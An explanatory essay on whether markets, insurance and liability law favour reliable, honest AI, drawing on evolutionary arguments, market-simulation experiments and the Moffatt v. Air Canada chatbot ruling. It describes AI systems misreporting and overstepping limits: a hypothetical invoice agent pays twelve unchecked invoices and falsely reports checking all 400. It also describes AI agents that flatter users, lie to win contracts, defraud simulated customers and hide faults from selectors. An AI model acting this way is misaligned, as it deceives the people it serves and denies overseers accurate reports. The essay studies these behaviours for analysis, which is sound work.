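# Do corporate buyers, insurers and courts select for reliable and honest AI?

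## How buyers, insurers and courts could decide which AI behaviour spreads

Companies buy AI systems to answer customers, search case law, write software and check invoices. When a system makes a mistake, contracts, insurance policies and court rulings determine whether the loss falls on the company that used it, the company that built it, an insurer or a bystander. They may also influence what kind of AI system companies build next, because a firm that loses money through an error-prone system has a reason to replace it, and the seller has a reason to fix it.

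Some writers on AI hold that competition will spread systems that deceive, flatter or cut corners, because such systems look good and cost little. Others hold that paying customers, backed by insurers and courts, push toward systems that are accurate, predictable and cautious. Much of the disagreement is about who buys AI, what they can see of it, and which company comes under pressure. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model. A deployer, such as an airline with a chatbot, uses a model in its own product or service. A loss to the deployer does not automatically affect the developer.

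### Variation, inheritance and unequal spread

Selection here means that people buy, copy and build on some variants of an AI system more than others because of how those variants behave. The idea comes from evolutionary biology. In 1970 Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three requirements: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. None of these involves genes, so they can also apply to things that are not alive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, applied them to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

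AI behaviour varies because rival developers sell different models, each model comes in several versions, and deployers add their own instructions, filters and data. Two airlines can run the same model, yet one airline's chatbot might guess at the baggage rules while the other's passes the question to an employee.

AI models do not reproduce, so inheritance is looser than in biology. But developers reuse the architecture, data and training environments of whatever worked last time, and they imitate their rivals. Hendrycks points out that this is enough for selection, which mathematically requires only that each generation resemble the one before it.

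Unequal spread means that some variants gain users, money and successors while others disappear. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes this to developers, consumers and regulators, whose choices influence which models people use, ban or copy. It likens training to the growth of a single organism, and distinguishes it from the selection that determines which trained models have successors. People still make that selection, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects them to keep doing so, at least initially, by allocating the computing resources that every lineage of models needs.

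One of Hendrycks's own examples is the web browser. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome because of errors and broken pages, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Optimists expect roughly the same to happen with AI, with customers leaving unreliable products and the companies that lose them copying more successful rivals.

### Does competition favour deceptive systems?

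Hendrycks nonetheless expects the process to end badly. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise restrain it. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that, intentionally or not, spreads a thing's own information at the expense of others. If he is right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. A few careful developers could not prevent this, because less careful rivals would outcompete them.

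Hendrycks connects the two claims with a story about delegation that he labels hypothetical. Companies hand work to AI because it is cheap. Employees check the output at first, then stop after months without a correction. Companies also set different limits for their agents. One tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a few things more, so it tends to earn more over many tasks.

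Hendrycks also makes a smaller argument that bears more directly on honesty. A product can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful. During training, people rate a model's answers according to what they believe is true, so when they are wrong, training rewards false answers. Hendrycks expects this to produce sycophantic models, which tell users what they want to hear. This argument assumes only that buyers cannot tell a good answer from one that sounds good, so it could apply to ordinary AI products today.

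Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker. He traces a line from Deep Blue, the IBM chess program whose rules engineers could inspect, through AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, to language models whose abilities surprised their makers. This shows a loss of transparency, but not that later systems mislead their customers more often. Hendrycks also accepts that economic incentives for safety exist, but judges that the desire for performance outweighs them. Much of his case depends on that judgement, and he offers no measurement to support it.

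The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's requirements but deny that selfishness follows. Their model is dog breeding, which has variation, inheritance and very unequal reproduction, yet has produced mostly meek animals because people kill or refuse to breed from dogs that attack humans. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and that the most important one here is whether selection is blind or guided by people with foresight. Biologists usually call a species domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that test AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

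Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that competition need not erode safety, provided that things like consumer preferences, strict regulation and liability law set the selection pressures. Airlines competed hard while flying became much safer, because passengers wanted safe flights above all and regulators pressed in the same direction. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Without such pressures, aviation's record does not predict how competition will affect safety. Aviation also has the advantage that crashes make the news, whereas a wrong figure in an AI-written report may never come to light.

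Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines. They add that nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in countless ways. Engineers also do not understand the insides of these systems well, like plant breeders before genetics, who occasionally produced a poisonous potato. And a system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich reply that this last objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and they set aside deception that does not build up gradually over generations because it would not be Darwinian. That limit is reasonable for a paper about evolution, but it does not address a buyer's worry about concealed faults. In *The Selfish Machine*, written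 for a general audience, Boudry (2025) also conceded that developers in a race may compromise on safety and release untested products.

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI systems that can evolve. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints in *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control weakens. This resembles the difference between domestic and feral animals. The three scientists nevertheless think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

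One objection is that nobody controls which AI models spread. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose parameters are public, so hobbyists and competitors also influence the outcome. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also produced dog breeds and medieval crops, and that varied tastes make convergence on one bad type less likely. Müller and his co-authors also argue that a developer may select for docility while the platforms that use its model select for engagement, or that the market may reward an early release over a safe one. Boudry agrees that this happens, but compares it to companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, and blames the harm on human profit-seeking rather than blind evolution. This may answer the worry that machines will escape human control, but it should not reassure anyone who hopes that markets will favour honest AI, because customers chose to buy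 the addictive cigarettes.

In July 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against grave harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that the principle ignores what is lost by forgoing a technology. They also argued that evaluators will see only the outward behaviour of complex systems, not their inner workings. Boudry wrote that this is probably true and carries some risk, but that breeders worked that way for millennia. The parallel seems imperfect, because a dog's temper shows over years of living with people, while a company may try out an AI product for only a few weeks.

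Both sides now agree that outcomes depend on who selects and by what criteria. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on a small scale in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* by changing what a simulated market paid for. Boudry's side has the stronger argument about selfish, power-hungry machines, at least while people control which models get built. But the domestication argument also implies that customers who enjoy agreement select for flattering assistants. Boudry himself describes today's systems as obedient and helpful "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic".

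### Reliability, honesty and caution

"Well-behaved" can mean reliable, honest or cautious, and a buyer can get one of these qualities without the others. Reliability means giving correct and consistent results on the task the customer bought the system for. Honesty means not asserting what the system has reason to think false, and not hiding its actions or the gaps in its knowledge. Caution means declining, asking or stopping when an answer or action may do harm or exceed what someone authorised.

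Suppose a company has an AI agent check 400 supplier invoices against its bank records and then release the payments. The connection to the bank fails for twelve invoices. The agent copies the amounts from those invoices instead, releases all 400 payments and reports that it checked every one. All the amounts turn out to be right, so its results are reliable, but its report is false and it made twelve payments without the required check. A second agent might disclose the twelve failures and pay anyway, which is honest but incautious. A third might refuse to pay any invoice above a trivial sum, which is cautious but leaves most of the work to the company.

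The finance director who counts wrong payments will find none in the first agent's work and may well renew the contract, which would reward the seller for reliability alone. The agent's false report does no harm until one of the unchecked amounts is wrong, and even then the company has to discover that the agent never did the check.

### What an informed buyer pays for

Economists who study accidents use a simple formula to describe when customers will pay for safety. An informed buyer compares products by *p + q × h*, the price plus the expected harm, where *p* is the price, *q* is the probability that the product causes harm, and *h* is the size of that harm in money.

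Suppose a customer is choosing between two contract-review tools, and a mistake would cost it $500,000. The first tool costs $20,000 a year and has a 4 per cent yearly chance of such a mistake, so its expected yearly cost is $20,000 + $20,000 = $40,000. The second costs $28,000 a year and has a 1 per cent chance, so its expected cost is $28,000 + $5,000 = $33,000. The customer chooses the safer tool despite its higher price, without any lawsuit. Cutting the risk from 4 to 1 per cent is worth $15,000 a year to each such customer, so any fix that costs the developer less than that can pay for itself.

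All of this depends on the buyer knowing *q*. If the buyer guesses 2 per cent for both tools, the first appears to cost $30,000 and the second $38,000, so the buyer chooses the first, which is riskier. The careful developer has spent money on an improvement that nobody pays for, and may well drop it. This price comparison illustrates Hendrycks's point about appearing useful.

When errors are rare, a small test before purchase often can't show which AI system is more reliable. Suppose one system gives a wrong answer once in 250 questions and another once in 1,000. A buyer who checks 100 answers from each has about a 67 per cent chance of finding no errors in the worse system and about a 90 per cent chance in the better one. Many buyers will see two clean trials and choose on price. Buyers learn more once they use a system, but only where its errors become visible. A customer who asked for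 legal or medical advice may lack the knowledge to judge it even afterwards, and an agent may hide a step that failed.

An insurer that sees thousands of outcomes can estimate *q* far better than a single customer can, and could set premiums that reflect risks customers would otherwise miss. Evidence is needed to determine whether insurance reduces harm or only spreads its cost. Individual consumers are worse placed than companies to select for reliable and honest AI, because they seldom run tests, often pay little or nothing, and may prefer flattering answers.

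The formula covers product accidents, which harm the customer who uses the product. Accidents that harm anyone else are non-product accidents, and even a fully informed buyer has no selfish reason to count them. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, for example, most of the harm falls on the applicant, who loses a job. If *e* is the harm to outsiders, society bears *p + q × (h + e)*, but the buyer still compares tools on *p + q × h*. A perfectly informed employer will therefore choose the more harmful tool whenever it is cheap enough. Courts can correct this by making the employer compensate the applicant, which adds *e* to the employer's own losses. Reputation can have some of the same effect, provided outsiders learn what happened.

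Even a loss that lands on a deployer does not have to improve any model. The deployer can add a disclaimer, pay an employee to check the answers, take the chatbot offline, or sign a contract that leaves the loss with its own customers. The developer can patch one client's product with an extra instruction and leave the general model as it was. And a correction may remove only the errors that tests catch. A hidden disposition, a tendency to behave in some way under conditions that a buyer's tests do not produce, could survive every one of these steps. So the claim that buyers, insurers and courts select for reliable and honest AI depends on six conditions, which become six questions to ask of any particular case:

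1. Does anyone see the fault?
2. Does someone pay for it?
3. Does the cost reach the developer?
4. Is fixing the behaviour the cheapest way to escape the cost?
5. Does the fix reach the models that everyone uses?
6. Does the fix change the disposition as well as the visible behaviour?

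## A simulated market that paid for accuracy or for low cost

Price, marketing and habit affect what customers buy, so it is hard to tell how much customers in a real market reward accuracy. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a market and setting the payments themselves.

### How the market worked

Each run began with twenty AI agents that sold answers to arithmetic questions. Each agent was a language model plus a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes for it. All twenty used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. To make the prompts, the researchers had Claude write varied versions of one short instruction, which was to answer arithmetic questions and submit a number.

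In each round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through the steps only by writing them out in its reply.

Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. The accuracy market fined them 500 for a wrong answer and charged nothing for length, so an agent made money only if it got more than 80 per cent of its answers right. The token market had no fine for wrong answers but charged 1 unit for each output token. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies usually charge by the token. An agent in this market lost money on any reply longer than 100 tokens.

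Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the researchers randomly picked one of the five agents with the highest profit per round and had Claude rewrite its prompt for the new agent. The agents did not know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The instruction for rewriting prompts did not mention payment either, so no agent could plan how to make a profit.

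Claude's rewriting alone might still have changed the agents' behaviour, for example if it tended to make prompts more careful each time. To check for this, the researchers ran a neutral condition with no payments. Every round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones, so success didn't affect which agents were removed or copied. They ran each of the three conditions ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

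| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 500 for a wrong answer | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge of 1 per output token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral, no payments | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition's rise from 38 to 67 per cent was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), but with only ten runs the researchers could not rule out some bias towards careful prompts. Accuracy rose by 57 points, to 94 per cent, where the market fined errors and by 29 points in the neutral condition, so up to half of the improvement may have come from the rewriting. The fines still seem to have helped, since final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041). The evidence from the token market is stronger (p = 0.005), because accuracy there fell even though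 any bias in the rewriting would have raised it.

The surviving prompts in the accuracy market told the model to work step by step and double-check its calculations. Those in the token market banned explanations, and one began "You are a silent calculator". The token market also lost most of its variety. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from just one of the original twenty, while about five original lines survived in a typical run of the accuracy market. If customers in a market like the token market later began to care about accuracy, they would have few careful agents to choose from.

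### Why accuracy fell when nobody penalised it

The token market had no rule against accurate answers, but it charged for text, and accuracy collapsed because it depended on how much text the models wrote. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the intermediate steps, so prompts that shortened the text also cut those steps. Biologists call characteristics like accuracy and text length correlated traits, meaning traits that change together under selection because they share an underlying cause.

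Across all 1,751 agents, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate (the correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it comes from the model, not the market.

Selection therefore favors the traits buyers pay for, along with any other traits linked to them. A company that pays only for cheap answers may unintentionally get inaccurate ones. Similarly, paying for reliability might produce honest systems, if reliability and honesty go together in a particular model, or it might produce systems that hide their doubts. Pilgrim and colleagues expect most such links to be harder to foresee than the one they chose. They cite earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

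The paper's own experiment did not measure honesty or caution. Every agent submitted an answer in every round, even though an agent with less than an 80 per cent chance of being right would have done better to decline, assuming declining carried no penalty.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes a link between length and quality in a commercial product. Anthropic's new model wrote at length, so engineers instructed Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to limit final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

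In March the company had also lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays. It reversed that change about five weeks later because users said they preferred better answers. Customers noticed a loss of quality and got the developer to undo it, though this was not selection among rival products, since engineers made both changes on purpose. Anthropic admitted that it had at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

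Companies that buy AI usually weigh price against accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues left that combination for a follow-up experiment, but their figures allow a rough guess at the result. If a market charged 1 unit per token and also fined wrong answers, the careful agents from the accuracy market would spend 283 more units per question than the terse agents from the token market, but would make 84 fewer errors per hundred questions. They would come out ahead if the average fine per error exceeded 283 ÷ 0.84, or about 337 units. With a fine of 500 units, the buyer would have to catch about two errors in three for that to happen. If it caught fewer, the terse agents would earn more, even though they were wrong nine times out of ten. This estimate compares averages from two separate markets, and a prompt somewhere in between might earn more than either.

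### Competition for buyers who cannot check

In other experiments the buyers caught no errors, because they judged sellers only by what the sellers wrote. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports repeated findings that AI agents in markets behave worse once honesty conflicts with profit. Pilgrim and colleagues cite two experiments of this kind.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for the same electronics product, and twenty simulated customers, each a language model playing a character, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign speeches and with social media posts about news stories. In one variant, the model also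 learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models throughout to stay faithful to the source material. This training changed the models themselves, which the arithmetic market did not do.

With the comments included, the trained Llama model won about 56 per cent of its sales contests against the untrained version. Human volunteers also preferred its pitches, in 520 of 925 choices. The paper's abstract links the improvement to a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, as the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. El and Zou measured the untrained model three times and got between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent, so a rise this small could be noise.

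El and Zou found a much larger effect in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing invented figures rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. But the same training reduced Llama's share from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. They also repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Misleading sales pitches still increased, by 18 per cent on average relative to the untrained models, while invented figures in campaign speeches showed no average change. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that competing for approval encourages exaggeration in sales, and weaker evidence for the other harms. El and Zou suggest that real customers might do better than simulated ones, because they can look things up and punish sellers who invent facts.

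*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied bidding for contracts with six larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of fifty scenarios, two AI bidders competed for one client, and each had a private profile of its true abilities. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer can work within the budget but needs 21 days, while a senior developer can finish in 10 days but needs at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders wrote. After a session, one bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions.

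The rewriting helped the bidders win. When GPT-5 had no permission to deceive, its win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns that contained a false claim rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Both figures rose for all six models. But the models had made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before any rewriting, so competition mostly increased a behaviour they already showed. The starting win rates are hard to interpret, because models won between 0 and 10 per cent of contests whichever side they bid on, although the client was instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner.

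Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that no alternative can displace once it is common. Each bidder rewrote its instructions only once, which is not enough to test this claim. In a smaller trial with three models and ten scenarios, the researchers told some agents not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. With this advice, Gemini won every contest, but both Gemini and Kimi still made more than five distinct false claims per session. In nine new scenarios, the Qwen agent won 67 per cent of contests with the honesty advice and all of them with advice to deceive.

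The warning about reputation was also untrue inside the simulation, since no bidder had to deliver the work and no client found out. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture long-term effects on reputation, which matter a great deal for the argument about real markets. In the simulated online shop of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a seller earned $4 on an honestly described high-quality product, $1 on an honestly described low-quality one, and $6 on a low-quality product described as high-quality. Lying is more profitable in such a shop unless a later penalty takes away the extra profit.

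Repeat business does not necessarily supply that penalty. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 to play both the sellers and the customers in a market for credence goods, which are services, such as medical treatment, whose quality a customer cannot easily judge even afterwards. Only the seller knew whether a customer had a big or a small problem, so it could do too little work, do too much, or charge for work it had not done.

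Over 16 rounds, most customers kept buying because prices fell, but the sellers kept cheating them. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little consistent difference. Fraud became rare when the researchers changed the sellers rather than the market, by instructing them to care about fairness or about everyone's total earnings.

In a single-round version, Erlei and Meub also tried a liability rule that required sellers to solve the customer's problem. Under this rule, all the customers took part, although sellers could still overcharge them. The simulation enforced the rule automatically, but Erlei and Meub note that in practice a customer often cannot prove that an expert was negligent or dishonest.

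### What the arithmetic market leaves out

Pilgrim and colleagues present their work as a demonstration that AI agents can evolve under market pressure. They deliberately kept the design simple, using one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some of the settings in a pilot run. The result might differ for models that use a calculator or do long arithmetic without written steps, because length and accuracy would then be less closely related.

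The experiment's most favourable assumption is that every error is detected. Each arithmetic question has one correct answer, and the simulated market checked every reply immediately and never missed an error, which few real customers could do. The accuracy market also fined the agent directly, so the agent could not rely on the disclaimers and contract terms that a real deployer could use. Of the six conditions, the experiment therefore guarantees that someone detects the error and that someone pays for it, and it makes better answers the only way to avoid the fine.

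The simulation does not test whether the cost reaches the developer. Only the prompts evolved, while the underlying model stayed the same. This is close to what happens when deployers try different instructions, keep the ones that work and copy them from each other. Training a new model in response to lost sales is much slower and more expensive, and the developer may have many other customers who want something else. Because the gains were stored in the prompt, an agent from the accuracy market would presumably return to its old error rate if someone deleted its instructions.

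## Moffatt v. Air Canada: a company answers for its chatbot

In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, every wrong answer brought an immediate fine, but a customer of a real company has to notice the error, prove it and press for the money. Jake Moffatt did this after an Air Canada chatbot gave the wrong rule for a discounted fare, and won C$812.02 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The case was decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, with a limit of C$5,000 according to the law firm Lerners.

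### The 90-day rule

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

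Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 per flight. Moffatt paid full price for both flights, C$794.98 to Toronto and C$845.38 back to Vancouver. Air Canada refused the discount when Moffatt applied for it on 17 November.

On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct page and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The screenshot was important evidence because the airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked.

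### Why Air Canada was liable

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to keep its statements accurate. Moffatt had to show that five things were more likely true than not:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because the airline was providing a service and Moffatt was its customer.
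2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
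5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so Air Canada was as responsible for the chatbot's replies as for any fixed page.

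In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024), an email exchange among legal scholars, Barry Allan wondered whether the airline based its argument on defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for search results without human intervention. By contrast, Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that in June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich treated false claims in Google's AI Overviews as the company's own statements and rejected the defence that users could check the sources.

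Air Canada had similarly argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another. The chatbot's link to that page therefore did not excuse its wrong answer.

The tribunal gave the least reasoning for its finding of negligence. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the decision contains so little about why Air Canada was negligent. He suggests that the airline might have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless.

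The liability standard affects what companies have a reason to buy. A company that pays for nearly every harmful wrong answer gains from each error it avoids. If it pays only for careless errors, it can also protect itself by documenting its tests, and it owes nothing for the errors that remain. English law may move toward the second approach. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology. Its statement on AI harms suggests that courts should examine whether design, testing and deployment decisions were careless, rather than judge the output itself, according to a summary by the London law firm Slaughter and May.

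### How the award came to C$812.02

Rivers based the award on the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Air Canada was best placed to know that fare but filed no evidence of it, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380. Moffatt had treated that as the full price of each flight, but Rivers added fixed charges and tax, which brought the award below the C$880 Moffatt claimed.

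| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | C$794.98 | C$845.38 |
| Bereavement fare | C$380.00 | C$380.00 |
| Fixed charges | C$62.12 | C$67.12 |
| Tax at that fare | C$22.11 | C$58.13 |
| Total at the bereavement fare | C$464.23 | C$505.25 |
| Difference | C$330.75 | C$340.13 |

The differences add up to C$670.88, but Rivers awarded C$650.88 because of two arithmetic errors. The decision gives C$474.23 as the first flight's total at the bereavement fare and C$1,630.36 as the price of both tickets, and each figure is off by C$10 in the airline's favour. Rivers added C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The order came fifteen months after the flights.

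### What the ruling leaves open

Moffatt is a small-claims tribunal decision, so other courts need not follow it. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says that it created no new law and does not bind courts in England and Wales, but predicts that an English court would approach a similar dispute in much the same way. In an email exchange among Paul Daly and colleagues, Steve Hedley called the tribunal's analysis rather superficial. Daly added that lawyers generally do not represent parties before the tribunal, which may help explain why an Air Canada employee argued the case.

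The chatbot may not have used generative AI. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the ruling as one about AI hallucinations, meaning false output that a model generates. But an Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine, for its article *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the airline developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence either way. Sookman thinks that if the spokesperson was right, the decision merely confirms old law on programmed computers. In 1972, for instance, a US appeals court bound the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had made. Rivers did not have to decide how much care a company must take with a language model that answers most questions well but occasionally invents a rule.

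Rivers also did not decide whether the airline's contract terms could have protected it. Air Canada relied on its tariff, which contains its terms of carriage, but did not file the relevant part, so that defence failed for lack of proof. Kelvin Low, in the same email exchange, wondered whether the tariff contained a clause limiting the agreement to its written terms, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer. The law firm Cassels calls the airline's failure to disclaim the chatbot's accuracy a key factor in Moffatt's success, but this is the firm's interpretation, since Rivers's reasons do not mention a disclaimer. Cassels advises clients to limit liability for chatbot answers by contract whenever possible.

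Later judgments that apply Moffatt are hard to find. In the legal magazine Counsel, Jasper Wong describes Moffatt as apparently the only authority directly on whether chatbot providers owe a duty of care for negligent misstatements, and notes that Rivers found such a duty without citing any authority. *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, from the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, still described AI harm in July 2026 as an area where few cases had reached the courts. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha found no reported South African case on the point, though they think courts there may well reason as Rivers did.

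The ruling's influence in 2025 and 2026 seems to have come mainly through legal advice and commentary. The UK taskforce reached a similar position on websites, where it thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own. It also thinks that someone who merely passes on information as AI-generated output, without knowing whether it is true, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

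### What a wrong answer costs a deployer

Wong doubts that an individual harmed by one negligent chatbot answer would find it worthwhile to sue, and the cost to a deployer depends heavily on how many customers sue. In an invented example, an airline's chatbot handles a million chats a year and gives a wrong answer in 0.5 per cent of them. If 2 per cent of the affected customers claim and win C$812 each, the airline pays 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 × C$812, or about C$81,000 a year.

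Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, cites a 2024 estimate by the research firm AIMultiple that chatbots save organisations about US$0.70 per interaction. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used to convert C$812.02 to about US$570, a million chats would save the airline roughly C$1 million. The estimate is rough, but the claims would cancel the saving only if the estimate were about twelve times too high, so an airline that counted only these two amounts would keep the chatbot.

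The airline would also pay little for a better chatbot. Halving the error rate would avoid C$40,600 in claims, or about 4 cents per chat, so a supplier that charged more than that for the improvement would lose the sale. A wrong answer costs the airline an average of C$16.24, which is 2 per cent of C$812. Passing a question to an employee costs about C$1 more than letting the chatbot answer, so it saves money only when the chatbot has more than about a 6 per cent chance of being wrong.

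These amounts are small because 98 per cent of the affected customers recover nothing. The sums change if all 5,000 of them recover the C$650.88 that Moffatt won in damages:

| | 2% of affected customers win C$812 | Every affected customer recovers C$650.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | C$81,200 | C$3.25 million |
| Value of halving the error rate, per chat | C$0.04 | C$1.63 |
| Chance of error above which it pays to involve an employee | 6% | 0.15% |

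The right-hand column overstates the likely cost, since many wrong answers do a customer no financial harm. Still, a rule that made the airline compensate everyone would give it a much stronger reason to buy an accurate and cautious chatbot than individual small claims do.

A collective action might have a similar effect. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that the failure applied to every customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about this topic, but the tribunal's order covered only Moffatt. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that, depending on the circumstances, a company whose chatbot gives a wrong answer may have to find out whether it affected other users and remedy the harm. If a chatbot has fixed replies, the group of claimants would be easy to define, because everyone gets the same wrong answer. A generative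 model may word its errors differently each time, or make them only occasionally, which would probably make a collective action harder to bring.

Publicity is another cost, and the hardest to measure. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), by the Toronto law firm Lenczner Slaght, describes how a claim worth less than C$1,000 made international news within a week. There is no reliable figure for how many bookings Air Canada lost. In the invented example, if the airline earned C$20 per booking, it would have to lose about 46,000 bookings to cancel the rest of its saving.

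A chatbot's error can bring a company bad publicity without a lawsuit. In April 2025 a support chatbot at Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. PYMNTS reports that the chatbot had invented the policy, and that the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company's correction reached users. It spread quickly because many customers cared about the rule and could compare it with their own experience.

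Bad publicity may also encourage companies to hide errors. National Magazine quotes Sookman asking whether Air Canada would have been better off settling with Moffatt, though he adds that it may have tried. A quiet settlement compensates one customer but leaves others unaware of the fault, including any airlines considering the same chatbot.

### Who paid, and what could change

Moffatt noticed the fault and Air Canada paid for it, but nothing shows that a developer bore any of the cost. The decision names no supplier. The law firm Lenczner Slaght notes that if another company had provided the chatbot's platform, the airline could have brought it into the case and sought a contribution. The supplier would presumably have blamed Air Canada for training the chatbot badly. Meghan Bridges, a litigator at the firm, told National Magazine that the big unanswered question was whether an AI company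 owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. Without such a duty, a developer would bear the loss only if its contract with the deployer required it.

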